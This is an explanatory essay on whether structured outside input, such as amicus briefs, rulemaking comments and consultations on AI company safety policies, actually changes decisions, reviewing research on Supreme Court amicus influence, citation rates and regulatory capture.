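# Outside submissions to AI companies and AI regulators: do they change decisions?

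## What is structured outside input, and how could one tell whether it works?

AI companies govern their own conduct through safety policies that define when a model is too dangerous to release, rules for how a model should behave, and reports on the risks of models already in use. Governments write regulations and guidance for the same companies. Both now regularly ask outsiders for their views, and critics suspect that these requests are mostly for show.

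Structured outside input means submissions or reviews that people outside a deciding body make through a set channel, under known rules, on a named decision. This definition excludes private lobbying, press criticism and whistleblowing, though any of these may move a decision more than a formal submission does. Private lobbying targets a named decision, but no known rules determine who gets a meeting, and outsiders rarely learn what was said. Press criticism doesn't come through a channel the company set up. A whistleblowing employee is an insider, and usually speaks against the employer's wishes. All three tend to happen at the same time as the formal process, which causes many of the problems described below.

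### The channels

The channel with the longest record is the amicus brief, a written argument that a non-party, called an amicus (plural amici), files in a court case. Kearney and Merrill (2000), in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court*, report that amici filed briefs in about 10% of the US Supreme Court's cases in the early twentieth century and in 85% of its argued cases by the century's end.

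Notice and comment is the procedure by which US federal agencies generally make rules. An agency publishes a draft, anyone may send written comments, and the agency must consider them before it issues the final rule. It must also respond publicly to significant comments and give its reasons. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains that the governing statute requires only "consideration" and a concise statement of the rule's basis. Judges added the duty to respond, and the Supreme Court first described it as a procedural requirement in 2015. Agencies may still pass over comments that are obscure, speculative or buried in a long document.

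A request for information is an official call for views before any draft exists. The body that issues it usually has no duty to answer submissions. The US government used one in 2025 to consult on its AI Action Plan.

Two channels are specific to AI companies. In an external review, outsiders examine a company's safety reasoning using non-public material the company gives them. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside the company with close to an employee's access, and can therefore see how a safety document was written as well as what it contains.

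Public consultation is the loosest form. A company or public body asks the general public, or a sample of it, what a policy should contain. Respondents need no expertise, and the organiser decides what to do with the answers.

### A ladder of effect

Whether a submission "worked" is really five questions, and people who disagree about the answer are often talking about different ones. In order of difficulty:

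1. Did anyone with a hand in the decision read it?
2. Did the deciding body cite or answer it?
3. Did the text change?
4. Did the decision change, so that somebody now has to act differently?
5. Was the result better?

Officials can read every response to a request for information without replying to any of them, or reply at length without changing anything. In a 2026 study of 854 federal rules, summarised in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), Love found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, which Love attributes to their building a record to defend in court. Citation is also a weak sign of influence in the courts, where Kearney and Merrill found that cited briefs were no more likely than uncited ones to be on the winning side.

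The law mostly requires agencies only to reply to comments. In *Little Sisters of the Poor* (2020), which Levin discusses, two federal departments issued a rule, then took comments and changed nothing. A lower court held that they had not kept an open mind. The Supreme Court reversed because it found no open-mindedness test in the statute.

An agency can change a rule's text without changing its decision. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of US rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while substantive requests did markedly worse. The amount of rewording is not a reliable measure of whether the decision changed either. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used software to compare draft and final rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Among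 the provisions that drew the most comment, the software classified 58 as merely edited. The two researchers then read both versions of each provision and asked whether a regulated firm would have to behave differently. Only 15 remained in that class, because changing a few words had often changed what the law required.

A submission can change what happens without anyone agreeing that things improved. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), again on Levin's account, the agency had designed a plan for 23 states to reduce pollution that drifts across state lines, and legal disputes then cut the number to 12. Industry commenters had objected that a plan with reduced coverage would no longer be cost-effective. The Supreme Court halted the plan because the EPA had given no reasoned reply. Four dissenting justices answered that only one comment among a huge number had raised the point, ambiguously, and that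 the lapse had probably made no difference to what the EPA decided. The comment succeeded if success means affecting the outcome, but that doesn't show whether it was good for the air or for the quality of regulation.

A powerful group can also influence a decision without submitting anything, because officials who know what it would say may write the draft to satisfy it in advance.

### Why influence is hard to measure

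The political scientist Andreas Dür uses a standard definition of influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and the outcome. Causation is hard to establish because outsiders can see what a group asked for and what the final text contains, but not what the text would have been if the group had kept quiet.

A final policy can match many outside requests even if few of them changed it. Suppose an AI company publishes a draft safety policy and outsiders send in 100 distinct requests. The final policy matches 60 of them, and the company announces that it adopted 60% of what people asked for. But 50 of those 60 asked the company to keep something already in the draft. The remaining 50 of the 100 requests asked for something new, and the company granted 10 of them, so at most 10 changes can be credited to the consultation.

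The consultation caused at most 10 changes, because the company might have made some of them anyway. Suppose one could also list 50 comparable changes that nobody requested, and that the company made 5 of them. A change then had a 10% chance of being made without a request and a 20% chance with one, so the best estimate of how many changes the consultation added falls from 10 to 5. This estimate depends on the two lists being comparable, which is the hardest condition for researchers to meet.

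The ceiling does not count submissions that protected provisions already in the draft. Some of those 50 provisions might have been removed if their supporters had stayed silent while opponents pressed for deletion. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) counts this among the main obstacles to measuring influence, because a group that gains nothing may still have prevented a worse outcome.

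Researchers who study real decisions face the same choice of baseline. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that estimates of interest groups' success in the European Union depend on whether the researcher accounts for the reversion point, which is the policy that would apply if no new one passed.

Fan and Yao's EPA data offer a real counterpart to the invented example. They split the draft rules into single obligations, such as a deadline, a threshold or a reporting duty, and looked for comments on each. Comments addressed 684 of the 12,243 proposed obligations, or 5.6%, but the agency revised about half of all the obligations between draft and final rule. Even if it had revised all 684, they would make up only about 11% of the revisions. Fan and Yao's software may have missed comments that made a point in unfamiliar words, so the true share could be higher, but agencies clearly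 rewrite much that no commenter has mentioned. Counting every change as proof of listening would therefore overstate how often agencies listen.

A subtler error arises because submissions are not randomly distributed. Strong cases attract more supporters, but would often have won without them. Contested rules draw comments and also get rewritten, perhaps because of lawsuits or review by the White House budget office. In Fan and Yao's data, the EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed, against 51.5% of the rest. This gap suggests influence, but when they compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the result was inconclusive. The odds ratio was 1.54, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 2.87. That interval includes both no effect and a sizeable one, so the result does not show that comments do nothing.

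Outside parties also contact regulators privately. Jotwell, a site where law professors review one another's work, summarises a study of ninety EPA rulemakings on toxic air pollutants. Before publishing a proposal, the agency had an average of 178 contacts with outside parties per rule, more than twice the average number of comments it later received. If a firm makes the same argument in a meeting and in its written comment, one cannot tell from the final rule which one had an effect. Some groups may have influence without doing either. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), a survey of interest group leaders in eight European political systems, found that larger organisations report getting more of what they want even when they lobby little. The leaders' perceptions could be wrong, but the pattern is what one would expect if officials take large organisations into account without being lobbied.

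Researchers measure influence in three main ways, and Dür finds fault with all of them. They can compare what groups wanted with what was decided, which tends to overstate influence for the reasons given in the invented example. They can trace the process step by step through documents and interviews, which tends to understate it because gaps in documents or access can look like a lack of influence. They can also ask the participants, but the answers may conflict. In European trade policy, campaign groups complained to researchers that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of campaign groups. Dür recommends combining methods whose errors run in opposite directions, which is sensible but leaves open what to do when the methods disagree.

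A rejected submission is just as hard to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether its arguments failed to persuade or the decision had already been made. In 2026 the council that accredits US law schools backed repeal of its Standard 206, on diversity, after most commenters had asked it not to. The Stanford law professor Richard Thompson Ford, whose remarks appear in *Do Notice and Comment Periods' Data Influence Policy Decisions?* (2026), acknowledged that the arguments against repeal might have failed to persuade the council, but he suspected that most members had already made up their minds.

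### Capture and the quality of the signal

Influence can be good or bad. The bad kind is usually called capture, when a regulator or other decision-maker serves the interests of those it oversees instead of the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture more strictly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, as quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* The shift away from the public interest must be consistent or repeated, and must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

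Carpenter and Moss are strict about evidence of capture because people allege it so freely. Their best example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new railway regulator because it would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one interested observer predicted it. Carpenter has since written in ProMarket that society still hasn't settled on the measurements or warning signs that would identify a captured agency.

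Information capture is influence gained by controlling the volume, complexity or sources of the evidence that a decision-maker sees. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described it in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). US agencies must consider whatever they receive, and nobody who sends material has to condense it. A party with enough lawyers and engineers can therefore overwhelm both the agency and its opponents, and it wins when the others run out of resources to keep up. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, or when the dominant party doesn't intend to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss, by contrast, require intent. Wagner's broader concept is more useful for AI, because the firms under scrutiny often hold the data and expertise that a regulator or reviewer needs, whatever their motives.

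The duty to respond can make matters worse. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research which found that organised interests submitted enormous comments that seemed designed to "pack the record" for later lawsuits. Individuals mostly sent mass comments that contained little new.

Both are failures of signal quality, which is how much true, new and relevant information a submission gives the decision-maker. Volume is a poor guide to it. *Public Pressure*, a study of who writes to US agencies and why, finds that most comments belong to organised campaigns and resemble signatures on a petition. A petition shows how many people a group can mobilise, but it doesn't show an engineer that a threshold is set wrong. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

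### What courts and agencies can teach about companies

AI companies have been taking outside submissions for only a few years, and they seldom publish the drafts, submissions and replies that researchers need to compare. Courts and agencies have decades of records containing all three. Researchers can also use these records to study questions that apply to any body that invites comment, such as whether citing a submission shows that it influenced the decision, or whether the number of submissions matters.

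The comparison has limits, because courts, agencies and companies have different obligations. A court must decide the case before it and give reasons, so an amicus knows there will be a ruling and can look for signs of the brief's influence in the opinion. An agency may abandon a rule, but if it issues one after ignoring a significant comment, it can be sued, as happened to the EPA in *Ohio*. A company has neither duty. It can drop the question, leave the submissions unread or adopt the opposite policy, and the people who wrote in have no claim against it unless it made a binding promise. Governments are in much the same position when they issue a request for information, so official consultations on AI may be more like a company's than like notice and comment.

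Outsiders do not necessarily matter less to companies than to agencies. Agencies answer comments partly to protect themselves in court, so their answers reveal little about what persuaded them. A company that publishes a reasoned reply when no judge requires one may be more sincere, or may only want good publicity. Companies can also show reviewers confidential material that no amicus or commenter would see.

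*Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) finds that the administration has curtailed public participation in rulemaking over the past year in broad and new ways. Most research on public comments describes how agencies worked before these changes.

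## Do amicus briefs change the outcome of cases?

Nearly every Supreme Court case ends with a winner and a loser, so researchers can test whether the side with amicus support wins more often, which they can seldom do for a consultation. They have studied the question since 1971, and their findings conflict.

The petitioner is the party that lost in the lower court and wants the Supreme Court to reverse that court's decision. The respondent won there and defends it. Amici may file at the petition stage, when the Court chooses whether to hear the case, and again at the merits stage, when it decides the case. Most of the research concerns the merits stage.

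### Three models of judging

What one expects a brief to achieve depends on how one thinks judges decide, and Kearney and Merrill distinguish three models.

Under the legal model, judges try to reach the result that the law requires, as trained lawyers understand it. A brief helps if it contains a relevant argument or fact that the parties left out. Ten briefs that repeat a party's case should help no more than one, and may do harm by wasting the judges' time. The Court's rules on amicus briefs reflect this view.

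The attitudinal model, which dominates political science, assumes that justices have fixed political preferences and vote on them. A justice then needs only the question at issue and the basic facts to know which side she prefers, so amicus briefs should have no measurable effect. In one variant, justices also worry about whether Congress and the president will resist their rulings, so they would pay attention to the Solicitor General, who represents the US government in the Court, and to few others.

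The interest group model assumes that justices have no strong views about most cases and want the approval of organised groups, either for their own reputations or for the Court's standing. A justice could then learn what she needs from the names on the briefs' covers, and the side with more briefs should win more often, whatever the briefs contain. Kearney and Merrill drew this model from Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), where the Court protected the confidentiality of psychotherapy. Fourteen briefs, mostly from professional associations, had supported that result, and none had opposed it. Scalia wrote that this was no surprise, because no self-interested organisation is devoted to pursuing truth in the federal courts.

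These models can also apply to people other than judges. Officials or company staff who invite comments may be looking for information, may have already made up their minds, or may be counting supporters.

### Fifty years of decisions

To test the models, Kearney and Merrill assembled all 6,141 cases that the Court heard and decided from its 1946 term through its 1995 term, and recorded who won and how many amicus briefs supported each side. In cases without amicus briefs, petitioners won 60% of the time and respondents 37%, with mixed results in the rest. Petitioners win more often because the justices tend to take cases they think the lower court got wrong.

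They then looked for other cases as lopsided as *Jaffee* and found none, so they used cases with smaller imbalances. The table gives the change in the petitioner's win rate from the 60% benchmark, in percentage points. The last column excludes cases in which the Solicitor General took part, either as amicus or as a party's lawyer.

| Amicus briefs in the case | All cases | Cases without the Solicitor General |
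|---|---|---|
| One for the petitioner, none against | +6.7 (545 cases) | +6.4 (204 cases) |
| Two for the petitioner, none against | +10.5 (165) | +18.9 (61) |
| Three or more for the petitioner, none against | −1.1 (121) | +8.5 (41) |
| One for the respondent, none against | −4.3 (400) | −14.6 (155) |
| Two for the respondent, none against | −10.5 (146) | −23.9 (53) |
| Three or more for the respondent, none against | −3.5 (112) | +0.2 (40) |

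Up to two briefs, these figures seem to support the interest group model. The pattern doesn't hold at three, as it should if justices were counting supporters. Kearney and Merrill offer two explanations. One or two briefs may be enough to supply whatever the party's lawyers missed. Or cases that draw many briefs may be prominent political disputes, in which justices vote on their preferences and briefs matter less. Kearney and Merrill find the second explanation more plausible. If they are right, the number of briefs partly reflects the kind of case, so it is harder to attribute the results in any row of the table to the briefs themselves.

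The last column is also less reliable than it looks. When Kearney and Merrill removed only the cases in which the Solicitor General was an amicus, most of the differences shrank towards zero. When they also removed cases in which the Solicitor General represented a party, the differences became larger than they had been before any cases were removed. Because the results depend so much on which cases are included, no single result deserves much weight. With 41 cases, chance alone could shift a win rate by about 14 points in either direction. The 60% benchmark also still included the government's own cases, so the comparison isn't like for like.

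A regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others constant, at first gave similar results. One unopposed brief for the petitioner was associated with a 27% rise in the petitioner's odds of winning, and two with a 50% rise. Unopposed briefs for the respondent were associated with falls of 20% and 45% in those odds. Kearney and Merrill then accounted separately for four frequent filers: the Solicitor General, the states, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation. Among the remaining briefs, an imbalance between the two sides no longer had a statistically significant effect. There may have been too few cases left to detect an effect, or the frequent filers may have accounted for all of the earlier one. An occasional filer therefore can't assume that the 7 and 10 points in the table apply to its own brief.

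Kearney and Merrill still cautiously favour the legal model, partly because amici seemed to help respondents more. Across all the briefs in the data, the petitioner win rate was less than 1 percentage point above the benchmark when briefs supported petitioners, and about 7 points below it when they supported respondents. The Court takes only about 4% of petitions, so a petitioner usually needs a very good lawyer to get a case heard. A respondent may simply keep the lawyer who won in the lower court, and a skilled amicus can then add what that lawyer overlooked.

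The explanation is ingenious, but they did not measure the quality of the respondents' lawyers, and the pattern has not lasted. Mann and Fronk (2021), in *Assessing the Influence of Amici on Supreme Court Decision Making*, examined 386 cases and 4,500 amicus filings from the 2013 to 2018 terms and found that the effect was much more similar for the two sides. Respondents may now hire specialists too, or the earlier gap may have had another cause.

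Kearney and Merrill also compared cases with exactly one brief on each side, leaving out the Solicitor General and the states. Petitioners did about 8 points better when their amicus's lawyer had more Supreme Court experience, and about 10 points worse when the respondent's amicus's lawyer had more. This is consistent with the legal model, but the two groups had only 56 and 64 cases and the result was not statistically significant.

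### The Solicitor General

The Solicitor General has a stronger record than other amici in almost every study. Petitioners won about 17 percentage points more often than the benchmark in the 578 cases where the Solicitor General backed them, and about 26 points less often in the 296 where the Solicitor General backed the respondent. The political scientist Jeffrey Segal, whose earlier work Kearney and Merrill review, found that the side the Solicitor General supported won about 75% of the time between the 1952 and 1982 terms. The rate was similar across issues, as the Court's membership changed, and whether the Solicitor General took a liberal or conservative position.

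Some of this may come from choosing cases well, since an office that cares about its standing with the justices has reason to back likely winners. But the Solicitor General filed in about 6% of cases in the first decade of Kearney and Merrill's data and almost 29% in the last, while the advantage to petitioners fell only from 15 points to 13. If the office had mainly been picking easy wins, its record should have worsened more as it filed in more cases. The Court also often invites these briefs, and in those cases the Solicitor General chooses only which side to support.

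The justices attribute the Solicitor General's success to the office's reputation for stating the law accurately. The Court may also be deferring to the executive branch. Experience is a third possible explanation, since the political scientist Kevin McGuire found that the Solicitor General did no better than other lawyers who had appeared before the Court as often. Which explanation is right matters for other bodies that take submissions, because any outsider could build up experience and a record of accuracy over many filings, but very few can speak for the government.

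### Information or numbers?

Kearney and Merrill counted briefs, but many organisations can sign a single brief. Comparing the number of briefs with the number of signers can help show why briefs might work. In *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services*, a 1989 abortion case, one side had 47 briefs from 85 organisations and the other had 31 briefs from 335. The second side had the advantage if justices treat amici as a rough opinion poll, but the first did if justices want arguments, since an extra signature adds no argument to a brief.

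*Friends of the Court* (Collins 2004) used this difference to test the two accounts against each other in 4,836 cases from the 1953 to 1985 terms. His model included the number of briefs filed for each side and the number of organisations that had signed them. He also controlled for the Solicitor General's support, the parties' resources, the fit between the petitioner's position and the Court's politics, whether the Court had chosen to take the case, and whether lower courts disagreed on the question.

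The petitioner's chance of winning depended on the number of briefs, not the number of signatories. With every other factor at its typical value, a petitioner had a 71.8% chance of winning when nobody filed a brief. One unopposed brief for the petitioner raised it to 73.6%, and three raised it to 77.1%. One brief for the respondent lowered it to 69.4%, and three lowered it to 64.6%. An advantage of three briefs made less difference when both sides had many. With twelve briefs for the petitioner and nine for the respondent, the petitioner's chance was 74.8%. Collins thinks this is because the briefs repeat one another when there are that many.

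On these figures, each brief has a real but small effect of roughly 2 points. The Solicitor General's support added about 15 points for a petitioner and 24 for a respondent.

Collins did not read the briefs, and he admits that his test leaves a gap. Producing a brief costs much more than adding a name to one, so justices who wanted to know how strongly groups felt would have reason to count briefs and ignore signatures, which would produce the same data. His argument that the information in briefs matters rests partly on earlier research by James Spriggs and Paul Wahlbeck, who found that more than 65% of the amicus briefs in the 1992 term contained something that the parties' briefs did not. That shows that new information was available to the justices, but not that it changed their votes.

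### Does it matter who signs?

Supreme Court clerks can't read every amicus brief with equal care, and a familiar name is a quick way to choose which to read closely. *Best Friends?* (Lynch, 2004) surveyed the Court's law clerks and found that they at least skimmed most briefs. When several groups had signed one, clerks tended to consider who the groups were more than how many had signed.

Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013), in *Quality Over Quantity*, tried to measure the standing of the signatories. They treated every organisation that had signed an amicus brief as a point in a network and joined two points whenever the organisations had signed a brief together. They then gave each organisation a score, called eigenvector centrality, which is high if its partners also have high scores. In symbols,

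λxᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

where xᵢ is the score of organisation i, aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j have signed together and 0 if they haven't, and λ is the largest number for which the equations have a solution other than all zeros. Suppose A has signed with B and with C, but B and C have never signed together. Then λ is √2, and A's score is about 1.4 times that of either partner. The researchers calculated the scores afresh for each decade and gave each side of a case the score of its most central signatory.

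They related these scores to the votes of individual justices from 1946 to 2001. The standing of the signatories made no detectable difference when the liberal side had at least three more briefs than the conservative side, but it did matter in the great majority of cases, where the liberal side had no such lead. In those cases, a large rise (two standard deviations) in the score of the top conservative signatory went with a fall of about 3 percentage points in the chance of a liberal vote. That is about as large as the effect of a similar rise in one party's resources. The same rise in score on the liberal side went with a rise of about 1 percentage point.

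These averages combine opposite effects on liberal and conservative justices. As the top liberal signatory went from the least to the most central, a fairly liberal justice's chance of voting for the liberal side rose from 74% to 83%, while a fairly conservative justice's fell from 46% to 39%. An argument should not become less persuasive because a better-connected group makes it. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues infer that some conservative justices treat a prominent liberal group as a sign of which side to oppose.

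Another possible explanation is that prominent liberal groups file in the most politically charged cases, where liberal and conservative justices would have moved apart anyway. This does not fully explain the pattern, because conservative groups faced no such penalty among liberal justices.

The five organisations that scored highest on the measure of standing in the 1950s included the perfume and cosmetics firms Caron, Chanel and Charles of the Ritz, all with identical scores. Five railways tied for first place in the 1930s. Such ties would be expected if the firms had all signed the same very large briefs, since a single brief links each signatory to all the others. It is very unlikely that the justices of the 1950s deferred to perfume firms. The results held up under other measures of centrality, but they are better evidence for a claim about well-connected groups than for one about trusted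 groups.

Mann and Fronk instead sorted filers by motive, and their finding is more useful for designing a consultation. Filings by academics, think tanks and others with little money at stake had much more noticeable effects than those by businesses and trade associations. Justices may discount what a company says in its own interest. The gap could also arise because a trade association may have to file whenever a case threatens its members, even if the prospects are poor, while a professor can wait for a case with a good argument to make.

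In the federal courts of appeals, one level below the Supreme Court, the filer's identity seems to matter less. Black (2018) found that the quantity of information mattered more there than the type of group supplying it. Collins and Martinek, in *Judges and Friends*, found that the effect of amicus briefs depended on the judge's ideology. According to Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues' account of that work, conservative judges responded to larger numbers of briefs from either side and liberal judges did not. This is nearly the reverse of how Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues found that conservatives reacted in the Supreme Court, and nobody has reconciled the two findings.

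### How much of this is cause and effect?

None of these researchers could assign briefs to cases at random, so strong cases may have attracted more briefs. The bias could also run the other way, since allies may rush to help a party that seems likely to lose. Kearney and Merrill mention a study of lawyers for the poor, who did worse in the Supreme Court when amici supported them. The briefs are unlikely to have caused this.

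One remedy is to compare similar cases. In a 1993 study that Kearney and Merrill review, Donald Songer and Reginald Sheehan found 132 pairs of cases from the same term, with similar parties and the same broad subject. In each pair, interest groups supported one party in one case and neither party in the other. Parties with support won no more often than parties without it. This is the best-known negative result in the field, but the matching was loose, with all labour disputes counted as one subject, and the sample was small enough that chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 12 percentage points in win rates. The study could have ruled out an effect as large as the Solicitor General's, but it could not have detected the 2-point effect that Collins later reported.

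To check whether groups favour likely winners, Collins used his model without the amicus variables to predict who would win each case. Predicted winners had almost the same number of briefs on average (0.619) as predicted losers (0.615). He concluded that groups either do not try to back likely winners or are bad at identifying them.

The conclusion depends on how well Collins's model could predict the winner, and its predictions were poor. Even with the amicus variables included, it was right in 67% of cases, while always picking the petitioner would have been right in 65%. An experienced lawyer who has read the lower court's opinion may predict the winner much better, and may file accordingly. The test shows that groups don't choose sides by the parties' resources or the Court's general politics, but they may still choose by the strength of the legal argument, which nobody in this literature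 has measured.

Comparing justices within the same case addresses this problem more directly, because all nine face the same facts and briefs. In *Assessing the Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Roberts Court*, Pacelle, Scheb and colleagues (2018) analysed 7,135 votes by individual justices in 793 decisions from the 2005 to 2014 terms. They controlled for the justices' ideology, the direction of the lower court's ruling, and the government's presence as a party or amicus. Briefs appeared to influence justices across the political spectrum, and moderates somewhat more than the rest, though the researchers call the relationship with moderation weak. *Friendly Fire*, a dissertation on the same Court, also found moderates more responsive, and found that influence grew with a side's advantage in briefs.

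If amicus briefs persuade justices, they should work best on moderates, who have the weakest prior commitments. But a strong legal argument would also work best on moderates, whether it came from an amicus or from the party's own lawyer. Comparing justices within a case can therefore show that some are easier to sway than others, but not whether the briefs swayed them.

Collins's design has faults, but it remains the best guide to the value of an ordinary brief because it combines a large sample with controls for the obvious alternative explanations. On his figures, a petitioner gains between roughly half a point and 3 points per brief, allowing for sampling error. That range doesn't account for unmeasured differences in the strength of cases, and modest differences would be enough to cancel the gain. An ordinary brief probably helps a little on average, but it may not help at all.

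Individual cases provide the clearest evidence that a brief can sometimes do far more. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), the Court overruled its own precedent and barred state courts from using illegally seized evidence, although only the ACLU, as an amicus, had urged it to. In *Knox v. SEIU* (2012), neither party asked the justices to reconsider the rules on how unions collect fees from non-members, but one amicus brief from a conservative legal group and two co-signers did. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues report that five justices took up its argument, even though the other side had twice as many briefs.

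When the Court adopts an argument that only an amicus made, the argument probably came from the amicus, though the justices might have thought of it themselves. The general strength of the winning party's case can't explain the Court's choice, because the party never made that argument. Such cases are rare, because the Court normally declines to consider issues that only an amicus has raised, and scholars remember them because they are striking. They show that this kind of influence happens, but not how often. Statistics on who won don't measure that frequency either, because a brief may change the grounds of a decision, and so the law that later courts apply, without changing who wins.

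### Getting a case heard

The evidence is stronger, and the apparent effects larger, at the petition stage. In *Organized Interests and Agenda Setting in the U.S. Supreme Court* (1988), Gregory Caldeira and John Wright found that one brief urging the Court to take a case significantly raised the chance that it would, and that two, three or four raised it further. The finding held after they controlled for other important influences, such as disagreement among the lower courts.

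*The Power Players Behind Supreme Court Petitions* (Feldman, 2025) covers 6,273 petitions filed since mid-2023 that the Court had already decided. More than half came from people too poor to pay the Court's fees, often prisoners, and the Court turned down about 99% of those. Among the 2,488 paid petitions, the Court granted 13.5% of those with exactly one amicus brief and 32% of those with more than one.

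Petitions with one brief succeeded 13.5% of the time, more than three times the rate for paid petitions with no brief, which Feldman's totals imply was below 4%. Feldman notes that 13.5% is slightly below the 14% success rate for all paid petitions, but that overall rate includes petitions with several briefs.

Much of the difference must come from the petitions themselves. A dispute that affects a whole industry will interest both the industry's associations and the justices. Lawyers who specialise in the Supreme Court also write better petitions and know which groups to approach. Feldman found that several groups repeatedly filed in support of the same lawyers. His figures don't control for any of this. Caldeira and Wright controlled for some of it, but their data predate the boom in filings. Caldeira, Wright and Christopher Zorn compared four terms between 1968 and 2007 in a later paper,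 which Feldman quotes, and found that the influence of petition-stage briefs had "steadily declined" as their number grew.

Of the cases argued in the 2024 term, 68% had attracted at least one amicus brief at the petition stage, up from 44% ten years earlier, according to a National Law Journal analysis summarised in *Want cert?* (2025). This increase doesn't show that the briefs worked, because the analysis covers only petitions that succeeded, and briefs may have become just as common among those that failed. Larry Ebner, a lawyer who files many such briefs, said the conventional wisdom is now that amicus support matters considerably more at the petition stage than on the merits.

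There are good reasons to think he is right. The justices choose from thousands of petitions a year, and many justices pool their clerks to sort through them, so anything that makes a petition stand out helps. Only four of the nine need to agree to hear a case, and agreeing doesn't commit them to a result. At the merits stage, they have full briefs from both parties and an oral argument, and amici have usually filed on each side.

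The justices also consider a different question at each stage. When they choose cases, they want to know whether a dispute matters to people other than the parties, and an outsider who pays for a brief is direct evidence that it does, regardless of what the brief argues. When they decide who is right, they learn little from the fact that a group cares about the answer. Similarly, any body that takes submissions can reasonably look into a problem because many people raise it, but their number is a poor guide to the solution.

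The two stages are connected, however. *The Downstream Effects of Certiorari*, a study of cases from 1986 to 1993, found that what happened at the petition stage affected the justices' later decisions, including whether to write separate opinions. This connection also complicates research on outcomes. If amicus briefs help persuade the Court to hear some weaker cases, those cases enter the merits-stage data with amicus support and then tend to lose. A study of win rates would count those briefs as failures, even though they changed what the Court decided to hear.

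## When do judges cite amicus briefs, and what does a citation prove?

Win rates can miss a brief's effects on a court's reasoning, so researchers search opinions for places where a justice names an amicus, quotes one or uses its wording. *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content* (Collins, Corley and Hamner, 2015) gives the example of *Craig v. Boren* (1976), where an ACLU brief was instrumental in getting the Court to adopt a new test for laws that treat men and women differently.

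### How often opinions mention amici

Kearney and Merrill searched their fifty years of cases for every reference to an amicus in a majority, concurring or dissenting opinion. The table gives the results as percentages. The first two columns of figures cover cases in which at least one amicus filed, the third covers individual briefs, and the last covers cases in which the Solicitor General filed as an amicus.

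| Period | Rulings that mention an amicus | Rulings that quote an amicus | Briefs quoted | Solicitor General mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1955 | 17.6 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 26.5 |
| 1956–1965 | 20.7 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 30.3 |
| 1966–1975 | 22.1 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 36.9 |
| 1976–1985 | 27.6 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| 1986–1995 | 37.0 | 15.4 | 3.9 | 47.0 |

The Court quoted fewer than one amicus brief in 25, so a lawyer who heard in 1995 that 37% of rulings mentioned an amicus could have overestimated a new brief's chance of getting into the opinion. The Court came to quote amici in more cases mainly because more of them were filing. Between the second decade and the last, the share of rulings that quoted an amicus more than doubled, while the share of briefs quoted rose only from 3.5% to 3.9%. The average number of briefs in cases with any amicus support rose from about two to five over the same period.

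Kearney and Merrill couldn't calculate what share of briefs the Court mentioned without quoting, because opinions often refer to a party "and its amici" as a group. The true figure must be higher than 4%, but nobody knows by how much.

The average also overstates how often the Court cites an ordinary filer. The Solicitor General filed about 8% of the amicus briefs in these fifty years, yet the Court mentioned the office in 402 (43%) of the 936 cases where it mentioned any amicus. The ACLU and the AFL-CIO also file often, but their citation rates showed no similar rise.

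Estimates of citation rates depend heavily on how citations are counted. The political scientist Lee Epstein reported that the proportion of opinions citing at least one amicus brief rose from 42% under Chief Justice Earl Warren to 68% under William Rehnquist. Kearney and Merrill think she divided the total number of citations by the number of opinions, so that an opinion citing three briefs counted three times. If so, her figure is the average number of citations per opinion and could have exceeded 100%.

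More recent counts show that some justices cite these briefs far more than others. In a 2024 article for Above the Law, a legal news site, Feldman counted each brief once for every opinion that cited it in the 2022 and 2023 terms. Neil Gorsuch and Sonia Sotomayor made 142 of the citations, and the other seven justices made 117. The 2023 ruling on affirmative action in university admissions and the 2024 ruling in *Grants Pass*, on penalties for sleeping outdoors, each had more than four times as many of these citations as any other case in its term.

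Feldman also found slightly more citations in dissents than in majority opinions. A citation in a dissent can't show that the brief persuaded the Court, because the dissenter lost. Feldman suggests that dissenters may cite amici to show that others share their view. Any count of citations across all opinions, such as Kearney and Merrill's, therefore includes many briefs that failed to persuade the majority.

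### Whether cited briefs win

Kearney and Merrill reasoned that if justices cite the briefs they find most useful, and useful briefs affect decisions, then cited briefs should be on the winning side more often than others. They took the majority and plurality opinions that cited exactly one amicus brief and dropped those where they couldn't tell whether the Court had ruled for the side the brief supported, which left 427 cases.

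Petitioners won about 63% of the cases in which the Court cited an amicus brief supporting them, against a benchmark of 62%, and about 55% of those in which it cited a brief supporting the respondent. These rates are almost the same as those for amicus briefs in general, so citation was not associated with extra success. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, since chance alone could move either rate by 6 or 7 percentage points.

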